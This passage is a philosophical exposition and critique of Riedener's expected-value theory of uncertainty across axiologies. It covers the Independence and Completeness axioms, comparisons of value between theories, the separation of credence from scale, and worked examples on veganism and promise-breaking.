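The toss is attractive because it gives both theories a chance, but that attraction disappears once the coin has landed. Suppose it lands tails and you get *y*. You now prefer *x* to *y*, so you would swap *y* for a slightly worse version of *x*, worth 30.5 on theory 2 and nothing on theory 1. You end up with either *x* or the worse version, when taking *x* for certain at the start would have been better on theory 2 and no worse on theory 1.

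Gustafsson (2022), in *Ex-ante prioritarianism violates sequential ex-ante pareto*, makes a similar objection to ex-ante prioritarianism, the view that raising someone's expected well-being matters more the lower it is. In the example, raising value on a theory likewise matters more the lower that value is. The objection isn't decisive here, since people who foresee the swap can choose *x* at once.

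Lara Buchak has made the best-known case for allowing such attitudes. Ahmed's *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* explains that Buchak accepts that maximising expected utility is enough for rational preference but denies that it is necessary. She rejects "global neutrality", the assumption that improving an act's outcome in one state by a fixed amount of utility always makes the same difference, whatever the act yields in that state or any other. If we apply her idea to axiologies, an improvement could matter more on the theory where an option does worst.

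Riedener admits that examples can count against Independence as well as for it. He mainly defends the axiom as compelling in itself, and argues that apparent counterexamples often lose their appeal once we see how they conflict with it. He also sees no special reason to be averse to axiological risk while being neutral about descriptive risk. This challenges people who treat the two differently, but it does not answer Buchak, who defends aversion to descriptive risk. Anyone she persuades will probably also find risk-averse axiologies plausible, and the theorem doesn't cover those.

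Dietrich and Jabarian (2019), in *Expected value under normative uncertainty*, show that people who agree on maximising expected value can still take the expectation from different perspectives when they face both normative and empirical uncertainty. The resulting theories differ in their attitudes to normative and empirical risk. Riedener's framework removes this choice by defining the value of a prospect on a theory as the expected value of its outcomes. Any caution about empirical risk is therefore already included in the values that we average across theories. Someone who wants a separate attitude to each kind of risk has to reject either this definition or Independence.

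### Fairness and finer descriptions

Some axiologies seem to violate Independence for reasons that have little to do with caution. Suppose Care and Helen both have a claim to something we can't divide, and Care's claim is twice as strong. It is better for Care to get it than Helen. But it may be fairer, and so better, to hold a lottery that gives Care a two-thirds chance and Helen one third than to give it to Care outright. Independence seems to rule this out, because the lottery only replaces a one-third chance that Care gets it with a one-third chance that Helen does, which is a worse outcome.

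Riedener replies by describing the outcomes more finely. "Care gets it after a fair lottery" and "Care gets it without one" are different outcomes, and if fairness matters, the first is better. The lottery is then no longer a mixture of the original outcomes, so the violation disappears. This reply works when an unfair history makes an outcome worse, but not for an axiology on which fair chances make a prospect better without affecting how good the outcome is. Riedener thinks such axiologies are rare and not very plausible.

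If we could always describe outcomes more finely, Independence would exclude nothing. But finer descriptions can't reconcile Independence with aversion to risk across theories. If hedging has no value on either theory, then "*x* after a hedged coin toss" and plain *x* are equally good on both. By the Pareto Condition they are then equally m-good, so one can't defend this risk aversion by saying that the first is m-better.

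### Infinite value and tiny probabilities

Continuity rules out infinite differences in value. On an axiology that values welfare, a world might be infinitely good if it contains lives for an infinite time and all of them are worth living. A lexical priority also violates the axiom. Suppose beauty matters, but only as a tie-breaker between prospects with the same expected well-being. Then any chance of a little more well-being, however small, is better than a great deal of beauty for certain. Describing the outcomes more finely doesn't remove the violation, because the theory does put well-being first.

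Riedener accepts that we should have some credence in axiologies like these. But he finds them comparatively implausible, because he thinks that, at least in finite worlds, nothing is infinitely better than anything else.

M-value could violate Continuity even if every axiology satisfied it, for example if theories with a credence below some threshold didn't count. Such a threshold has practical appeal because without one, a theory with a credence of one in a million can determine what is m-best if the differences in value on it are more than a million times as large as on the other theories. Riedener says only that thresholds seem as implausible here as they do for descriptive uncertainty.

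There is a stronger reason to avoid thresholds. As Riedener points out elsewhere in the book, there are infinitely many versions of speciesism, which differ in how much weight they give to animals. Someone could be nearly certain that some version is true but have only a tiny credence in each, so a threshold would discard them all. My Favourite Theory has a similar problem, because which theory is most probable depends on how finely we divide the theories. EVM avoids this problem, since splitting a theory into versions with the same values leaves the expected value unchanged.

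### Values that compare only roughly

Riedener finds completeness the least plausible of the axioms. The life of a successful musician may seem neither better nor worse than that of a successful lawyer. If the two lives were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it better than the other. But if the musician had played a successful serenade one evening instead of spending it dully with a migraine, the musician's life still wouldn't seem better than the lawyer's. So the two lives were not equally good to begin with, and neither is better than the other, although completeness requires one of these relations to hold.

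The same argument applies across theories. If you are uncertain whether beauty or welfare is what matters, there may be no exact exchange rate between some gain in beauty and some gain in welfare. Describing the outcomes in more detail does not help here either.

Riedener therefore proves a second theorem without Completeness. It uses slightly different versions of Independence and Continuity, and requires a best and a worst theory-outcome pair, each comparable with every other pair. It also adds a clause to the Pareto Condition. If two prospects are equally good on all theories but one, the first can be at least as m-good as the second only if it is at least as good on the remaining theory. The m-value ranking therefore cannot rank two such prospects if the remaining theory leaves them incomparable.

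The result is a set of value functions in place of a single one. *A* is at least as m-good as *B* exactly when

Σ *A*(*i*, *x*)V(*i*, *x*) ≥ Σ *B*(*i*, *x*)V(*i*, *x*) for every function V in the set.

Suppose, for example, that the difference in value between relieving Martha and relieving Baldwin is at least 4 and at most 19 times as large on the non-speciesist axiology as on the speciesist one. If Raphael's credence in the non-speciesist axiology is above 20 per cent, relieving Baldwin has the greater expected value for every ratio in that range, so it is m-better. If his credence is below 5 per cent, relieving Martha is m-better. If it is between 5 and 20 per cent, neither option is at least as m-good as the other. At a credence of 10 per cent, a slightly more effective painkiller for Martha wouldn't change this, as we would expect from the small-improvement argument.

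This removes the most serious restriction on the original theorem. But EVM then gives Raphael no answer over a range of credences, and a wide range of ratios could leave many real decisions unsettled. The new axioms still exclude theories that don't compare at all, and theories on which any difference outweighs every difference on some other theory.

### Why deontological theories don't fit

On a deontological theory, some acts are wrong even if they lead to better results, for instance because they violate someone's rights. To include such theories, Riedener replaces "better" with "morally preferable" and asks whether the theories obey the axioms.

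Transitivity causes less trouble than one might expect. On the view that we should compare two worlds only by the well-being of the people who exist in both, four worlds are enough to produce a cycle.

| World | Therese | Philine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | does not exist |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | does not exist | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |

World 1 is preferable to world 2, world 2 to world 3, world 3 to world 4, and world 4 to world 1. We can break the cycle by treating "world 1 when world 2 was the alternative" and "world 1 when world 4 was the alternative" as different outcomes. Many pairs of outcomes then have no ranking, because nobody could face a choice between them. But the version of the theorem without Completeness allows unranked pairs.

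The same move fails for Continuity and Independence. Suppose that exposing people to a risk of death for a minor pleasure violates their rights if the risk is above 1 per cent, but not otherwise. Exposing Juliette to a 1 per cent risk is then preferable to exposing both Lenardo and Valerine to that risk. Now suppose each option is mixed with a 1 per cent chance of an act that is certain to kill Juliette. In the first mixture, her total risk is 1.99 per cent, which violates her rights. In the second, nobody's risk is above 1 per cent. The second mixture is therefore preferable, contrary to Independence.

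We could again distinguish a death that involves a rights violation from one that doesn't. But on this view, whether you violate Juliette's rights depends on the risk you take, not on how things turn out, so no act could involve a violation of this kind in some of its possible results and not in others. The axioms require us to rank options that mix the two, even though such options are impossible. A theory meant to guide choice has no reason to rank them, but Riedener thinks an axiology does, because it is a theory of how good things are, whether or not anyone can choose them.

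We could invent the missing rankings without affecting anyone who was certain of the theory, but for everyone else the invented rankings would determine how much the theory counts against others. Replacing the 1 per cent threshold with a steep slope might satisfy Continuity, but Independence would still fail. Riedener therefore doubts that his argument can support a general theory of moral uncertainty. This limit is significant because many people who are unsure about ethics are unsure whether rights constrain the pursuit of good results.

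### The limits of the theorem

The axioms also can't be fully general rules for m-value, because m-value can satisfy them only if the axiologies do. Riedener draws the same conclusion for decision theory, since people can reasonably care about m-value and so their preferences needn't always satisfy the axioms. On his argument, mere doubt about an axiom is enough to show that it isn't a universal requirement on preferences.

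Riedener replies that the theorem still covers an interestingly large range of axiologies. But he also thinks we should have some credence in axiologies outside that range, so the theorem does not cover all of a reasonable person's uncertainty. Setting the remaining theories aside as improbable would use the kind of threshold he rejects. The theorem lets us weigh theories that satisfy its conditions against one another, but we would need a further principle to include the rest.

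The restriction is far more severe for uncertainty about EVM itself. An argument of the same form would apply only to theories of m-value that satisfy the axioms, and EVM is the only one of those that also satisfies the Pareto Condition. So someone who is 70 per cent confident in EVM and 30 per cent confident in My Favourite Theory can't use the theorem to weigh the two against each other.

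## Comparing value and credence across rival axiologies

The theorem assumes that we can rank options by m-value even when the axiologies disagree about them. Some philosophers doubt this because they think different theories share no common measure of value. Riedener quotes James Hudson, who in 1989 imagined someone unsure whether only pleasure or only self-realisation has value. Hudson called their units "hedons" and "reals", and concluded that she can't have an exchange rate between them because she is certain that one of the two is worthless. In 2012, John Broome made a similar point about total and average utilitarianism, which measure value in well-being and in well-being per person. He thought that averaging these would be like averaging a distance in kilometres and a speed in kilometres per hour.

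MacAskill finds the sceptics' arguments weak because they generalise from one or two examples. People also seem to compare value across theories all the time, as when they say that if Peter Singer is right, their duties to the global poor are much stronger than they had thought. Broome's analogy shows that the units themselves don't supply an exchange rate, but someone buying an electric car can still trade range against top speed, as long as something settles how much each matters to the choice.

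Riedener separates the question of what comparisons between theories mean from the questions of whether any of them hold and what makes them hold. Suppose you are unsure whether welfare or beauty is what matters. You might ask whether a bottle of Château Mouton Rothschild is worth as much on the welfare theory as a child's painting, a sketch by Paul Klee, or a Leonardo is on the beauty theory. The prospect-explication, which defines such comparisons by facts about m-value, answers only the question of meaning. It leaves open whether there are any such facts and why they hold.

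### Do the stakes explain the ranking?

MacAskill objects that defining comparisons in this way reverses the order of explanation. Kate has a credence of 0.8 in common-sense views about how to spend her money, and 0.2 in Singer's view that she has strong obligations to give much of it to people in extreme poverty. It seems appropriate for her to give because more seems to be at stake on Singer's view. We don't first judge that she should give and then infer how the stakes compare. MacAskill was criticising a suggestion by Jacob Ross, but he notes that Riedener and Broome share the view.

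Riedener replies that, on his definition, the comparison and the m-value fact are the same fact, so neither explains the other. M-value facts can still be explained, but not by facts about how large value differences are. He also asks what the objector takes those sizes to be. If the objector defines them another way, such as by how goods at different times add up, the same complaint applies to that definition.

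The first reply doesn't account for Kate's case, because if the two facts are the same, the stakes can't be the reason she should give. Riedener could still recover part of the intuition. On his definition, the ratio between the stakes corresponds to a break-even credence. If Kate's break-even credence in Singer's view is 0.05, this general fact explains why a credence of 0.2 is enough. His challenge to the objector works only against people who think that sizes of value differences need a definition. MacAskill instead suggests that amounts of value could be like amounts of mass on a view he takes from the philosopher Brent Mundy. On that view, one object is heavier than another because of the amount of mass each has, and these amounts are properties in their own right. If amounts of value exist in this sense, all theories share a scale from the start, and the stakes can explain why Kate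 should give.

### The Minimal Argument

To show that at least some comparisons hold, Riedener gives what he calls the Minimal Argument. Its target is the view that m-value is "radically incomplete", so that one option is at least as m-good as another only if it is at least as good on every theory with positive probability. Suppose you have a credence of 0.99 in an axiology on which all welfare counts, and 0.01 in one on which only human welfare does. You have two options:

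- A: a million non-human mammals live long, happy lives, but one person suffers a hangnail.
- B: the mammals live long lives of torture and agony, but the person has no hangnail.

A is clearly m-better than B, even though B is better on the human-only axiology, so m-value is not radically incomplete. If m-value also satisfies Transitivity, Independence, Continuity and the Pareto Condition, then theories weigh against each other in a constant way. Riedener defines a comparison between theories as nothing more than this constant weighting.

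This verdict implies only that avoiding the hangnail matters less than 99 times as much on the human-only axiology as sparing the mammals does on the one that includes animals, which is a very weak constraint on how the theories compare. The verdict is also no evidence against My Favourite Theory, which favours A too because the axiology that includes animals is far more probable. So a sceptic can accept the verdict and deny that it involves any comparison. Riedener thinks this is ad hoc, since the value of a prospect normally depends on both probabilities and values, and we can't ignore the values when they are hard to compare. A better reply is that My Favourite Theory violates the axioms, but then the argument will persuade only people who accept them.

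A sceptic could also accept that m-value is radically incomplete. This would be a serious drawback, because we could then rarely say that one option is m-better than another. Most people have some credence in many theories, and hardly any real option is at least as good as its alternatives on all of them.

### Comparisons from norms of belief

Riedener finds it implausible that facts as complex as those about m-value are fundamental. His explanation, constructivism, is that they come from norms about what it is reasonable to believe. Some philosophers think that moral truth is whatever results from an ideal process of systematising our moral beliefs. Riedener similarly thinks that the true comparisons are the ones we would reach by ideally reasonable deliberation about m-value. He suggests three norms, each of which applies other things being equal:

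- Simplicity: favour simpler distributions of credence over more complex ones.
- Conservatism: when you encounter new evidence, accommodate it with the least radical change to your credences.
- Coherence: favour credences that support one another.

Suppose you have always believed that only pleasure is valuable, and you now find some evidence that beauty is valuable too. The simplest view is that a given pleasure has the same value on your old theory as on the pleasure-and-beauty theory, while a ratio of 113.27 would need some special reason. Conservatism supports this view, because any other ratio would mean that you may have misjudged pleasure as well as overlooked beauty. Coherence also supports it if you think you would have missed the value of beauty by being insensitive to it, since that wouldn't explain a mistake about pleasure.

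Once the value of pleasure is the same on both theories, the other comparisons follow. If saving a painting is as good as 30 such pleasures on the pleasure-and-beauty theory, and your credence in that theory is 0.1, then saving the painting is as m-good as three pleasures.

The norms are less definite when theories have less in common. Riedener compares the pleasure theory with a quasi-deontological axiology, on which the only good and bad things are acts that follow or violate duties, such as keeping promises or helping others. Simplicity favours giving acts of beneficence the same value on both theories. But if breaking a promise is much worse on the quasi-deontological theory than failing to help, a lifelong believer in the pleasure theory would have missed something enormously important. Conservatism therefore favours giving everything on the quasi-deontological theory less value. What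 coherence favours depends on how you explain your possible mistake. If you think you idolised beneficence because you received little of it as a child, you have probably overestimated its value. Riedener offers no rule for balancing the norms and accepts that they often yield only a rough comparison.

### When prior beliefs differ

Conservatism makes comparisons depend on what a person used to believe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Albert always believed the pleasure theory and Lydia the quasi-deontological one, but each now has a credence of 0.5 in both theories. On the quasi-deontological theory, breaking a promise is as bad as 100 acts of kindness are good. Albert and Lydia are each considering breaking a promise in order to do 30 acts of kindness.

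Lydia gives an act of kindness a value of 1 on both theories because this lets her keep her old view of kindness. Albert gives it a value of 1 on the pleasure theory but only 0.1 on the quasi-deontological one, so that he doesn't have to think he may have been badly wrong about promises.

| | Pleasure theory (0.5) | Quasi-deontological theory (0.5) | Expected value of breaking the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
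| Lydia | 30 | −70 | −20 |
| Albert | 30 | −7 | 11.5 |

Breaking the promise is m-better for Albert and m-worse for Lydia, although they have the same credences in the same two rankings. Riedener denies that this makes truth relative to persons. On his view, Albert and Lydia reasonably believe in different "versions" of the theories, which differ only in how they count under uncertainty. He also points out that standard theories of rational belief don't always settle what people's initial credences should be. If Albert and Lydia had to decide together, they could apply the same norms from the standpoint of society.

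The comparison with ordinary credences is only partly reassuring. People who start with different credences often move closer together as they share evidence, but Albert and Lydia already have the same credences and still disagree about scale. Riedener leaves open whether people who follow his norms would eventually agree.

### Other accounts of comparison

Structural accounts avoid this dependence by using only the pattern of values within each theory. One of them, variance normalisation, rescales theories so that they all have the same variance, which is the average squared distance of the values from their mean. In his thesis, MacAskill uses it to give theories an equal say when they are *not* comparable. Riedener says that MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord also restrict it to certain theories in their 2020 book *Moral Uncertainty*, and accept other grounds for comparison.

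Variance normalisation has odd results as a general account of how theories compare. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, with or without a certain pleasure and with or without a beautiful object, and each good is worth 1 if it has value at all. On the theory that only pleasure has value, the outcomes are worth 0, 0, 1 and 1, with a variance of 0.25. On the theory that beauty has value too, they are worth 0, 1, 1 and 2, with a variance of 0.5. To make the variances equal, we have to reduce the values on the second theory by about 29 per cent, so pleasure would be worth less if beauty were valuable too.

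MacAskill describes the reverse process, in which Meursault stops believing in the value of art, then of other people's interests, and finally of his own happiness. He seems to think there is less and less value in the world. But on a structural account, the values he still believes in grow to compensate, until the last one disappears and suddenly nothing matters.

Christian Tarsney instead bases comparisons on facts about value itself, such as the fact that the value of pleasure doesn't depend on whether beauty is valuable. He argues that we already rely on similar facts under descriptive uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know whether a button will save five people or kill ten assumes that pleasure has the same value either way. Riedener replies that this assumption has an ordinary explanation, since if the value of a pleasure depends only on its intensity and duration, it doesn't depend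 on what the button does. But this explanation doesn't tell us what the pleasure would be worth if a different axiology were true. Tarsney accepts that his account may cover only small groups of theories with shared content. Riedener's norms cover more, but they rely on people's prior beliefs to compare theories as different as Albert's and Lydia's.

On Ross's account, theories can agree on every ranking and every ratio but still differ in absolute scale, for example in how much disappointment a bad outcome warrants. Riedener imagines two people who have the same attitudes in the same proportions, except that one feels everything more strongly. He thinks neither is mistaken about value and one is just more emotional.

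MacAskill has a more persuasive example. Sophie used to think that her friends' and family's welfare was worth more than strangers' welfare, and she now thinks that everyone's is worth the same. She may have decided that special relationships add no value, or that she has such a relationship with everyone. Both views rank options the same way, but people's welfare seems to be worth more on the second. Riedener's norms could allow for this, because Coherence would connect the scale to Sophie's explanation of her earlier mistake. The difference would then be in what it is reasonable for her to believe, whereas on MacAskill's account it is in the amounts of value themselves.

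### Separating credence from scale

Even if we know how theories compare, we need to know what it means to have a particular credence in one of them. This is difficult because credence and scale have the same effect on ordinary choices. Let d₁ and d₂ be how much better one option is than another on theories 1 and 2, each measured in that theory's own units. Suppose your credences are 1/3 and 2/3, and a unit on theory 1 is worth two units on theory 2. The difference in expected value is then

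⅓ × 2d₁ + ⅔ × d₂ = ⅔(d₁ + d₂)

With equal credences and equal units, it would be ½(d₁ + d₂). One of these numbers is positive exactly when the other is, so both ways of assigning credences and units rank ordinary options the same way.

Riedener thinks that the numbers people give when asked how confident they feel are too arbitrary to base important decisions on. Bruno de Finetti defined credences by bets, so that your credence in rain is 0.25 if you are indifferent between getting £1 if it rains and getting 25p for certain. This goes wrong if extra money matters less to you the more you have, and Frank Ramsey improved on it by deriving both credences and utilities from preferences. But a person may not care about moral value, so Riedener replaces preferences with judgments about m-value. Your credence in an axiology is the weight you give it in these judgments, once we remove the effect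 of scale.

Riedener uses two kinds of judgment to separate credence from scale. In the first, we rank options under stipulated probabilities for each theory, so our rankings reveal only the scale. In the second, we rank options in light of our actual uncertainty about the theories, so our rankings reveal the product of credence and scale.

His second theorem requires both rankings to satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and the ranking with stipulated probabilities to satisfy the Pareto Condition. It also requires them to fit together. Suppose two options differ only in what happens if a certain theory is true, and one of them is m-better in light of your actual uncertainty. It must then also be m-better under any stipulated probabilities that give every theory some chance. If these conditions hold, and no axiology ranks all prospects equally, there is exactly one probability distribution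 P, and a function *u* that is unique up to positive affine transformation, such that *a* is at least as m-good as *b* in light of your actual uncertainty exactly when

Σ *a*(*i*, *x*)P(*i*)*u*(*i*, *x*) ≥ Σ *b*(*i*, *x*)P(*i*)*u*(*i*, *x*)

Here *a*(*i*, *x*) is the probability that *a* leads to outcome *x* if theory *i* is true. The same *u* represents both the ranking with stipulated probabilities and each axiology.

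### Deciding whether to become a vegan

Riedener illustrates the method with someone who is considering becoming a vegan. This would increase animal welfare by some amount, but reduce human welfare by 60 per cent of that amount. The person is unsure whether animal welfare is worth as much as human welfare or only half as much. Three judgments provide the numbers:

1. Within each theory: on the equal-weight theory, killing a bear called Bruin is as bad as killing a human called Maria. On the half-weight theory, it is as bad as a 50 per cent chance of killing Maria.
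2. Scale: if each theory had a probability of ½, it would be equally m-bad for Maria to die only if the equal-weight theory is true or only if the half-weight theory is. So human welfare is worth the same on both theories.
3. Credence: in light of the person's actual uncertainty, it is equally m-bad for two people to die if the equal-weight theory is true or for one person to die if the half-weight theory is. So the credences are 1/3 and 2/3.

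| Effect of becoming a vegan | Equal-weight theory (1/3) | Half-weight theory (2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain for animals | 1 | 0.5 |
| Loss for humans | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The expected value is ⅓ × 0.4 − ⅔ × 0.1 = 1/15, so becoming a vegan is m-better, although the person thinks it is probably worse.

Without the judgment about scale, we could equally say that the person has equal credences and that human welfare is worth half as much on the equal-weight theory as on the other. The expected value would then be ½ × 0.2 − ½ × 0.1 = 0.05, so becoming vegan would still be m-better. Only the judgment about scale lets us tell credence and scale apart, and the decision doesn't depend on it.

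That judgment is also the hardest to make sense of, because it involves a probability that an axiology is true, but this probability is nobody's credence. Riedener suggests imagining that God chose the true axiology with a quantum device whose propensities we know. MacAskill, criticising a different proposal, says that a theory's objective chance of being true can only be 0 or 1. If he is right, the device is impossible. We may still be able to reason about it, but people's judgments about it are probably not clear enough to fix an exact scale.

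### Are these really credences?

In a 2011 article, Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argued that representation theorems can't provide foundations for decision theory. Most people violate the axioms, so they don't have the kind of credences the theorems define. Anyone who does have them automatically maximises expected utility, so telling them to do so is pointless.

Riedener answers that his theory requires everyone to satisfy the axioms, including people who violate them. If the vegan's judgments conflict, for example, some of them have to change. Meacham and Weisberg had considered this answer and objected that consistency alone never tells anyone which option to take. Riedener accepts that his rules only require coherence, but he thinks the same is ultimately true if we start from introspection. If the numbers you came up with led to absurd conclusions about m-value, you would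 revise the numbers.

This seems to answer the charge that the theory is trivial, but the theory remains very permissive. Someone could consistently judge that it is always m-best to do as they please. Riedener therefore distinguishes a subjective version of EVM, which uses people's actual credences, from an objective version, which uses the credences their evidence warrants. Only the objective version gives grounds for criticising this person, and those grounds come from norms of belief rather than from the theorem.

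Brian Hedden's worry is more practical: he reports few if any intuitions about what is m-better than what, so he would have little to start from. Riedener thinks most people do have some. Someone unsure about the value of equality, for example, would probably consider an equal distribution of welfare m-better than a grossly unequal distribution of slightly more welfare. That is plausible, but such judgments only roughly constrain credences and scales, and the vegan example relies on exact values for both.

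### Weighted Value Maximisation

Riedener also has a fallback theory that does without credences, which he calls Weighted Value Maximisation. It uses only the judgments that people make in light of their actual uncertainty. If these satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and a version of the Pareto Condition, there is a function *u* such that *a* is at least as m-good as *b* exactly when

Σ *a*(*i*, *x*)*u*(*i*, *x*) ≥ Σ *b*(*i*, *x*)*u*(*i*, *x*)

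Each theory has a constant weight, which is already part of *u*, and we don't ask how much of that weight is due to credence. In the vegan example, the half-weight theory gets twice the weight of the equal-weight theory. Becoming a vegan then has a value of 0.4 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so it is still m-better.

For ordinary decisions, this theory works as well as EVM. It can also take account of new evidence as long as the scales stay fixed, because evidence that doubles the odds of one theory against another also doubles its relative weight. But if someone gives speciesism a large weight, we can't tell from this theory whether they find speciesism probable or think a lot is at stake if it is true. Riedener prefers EVM because it lets us criticise people for giving a theory more credence than their evidence supports.
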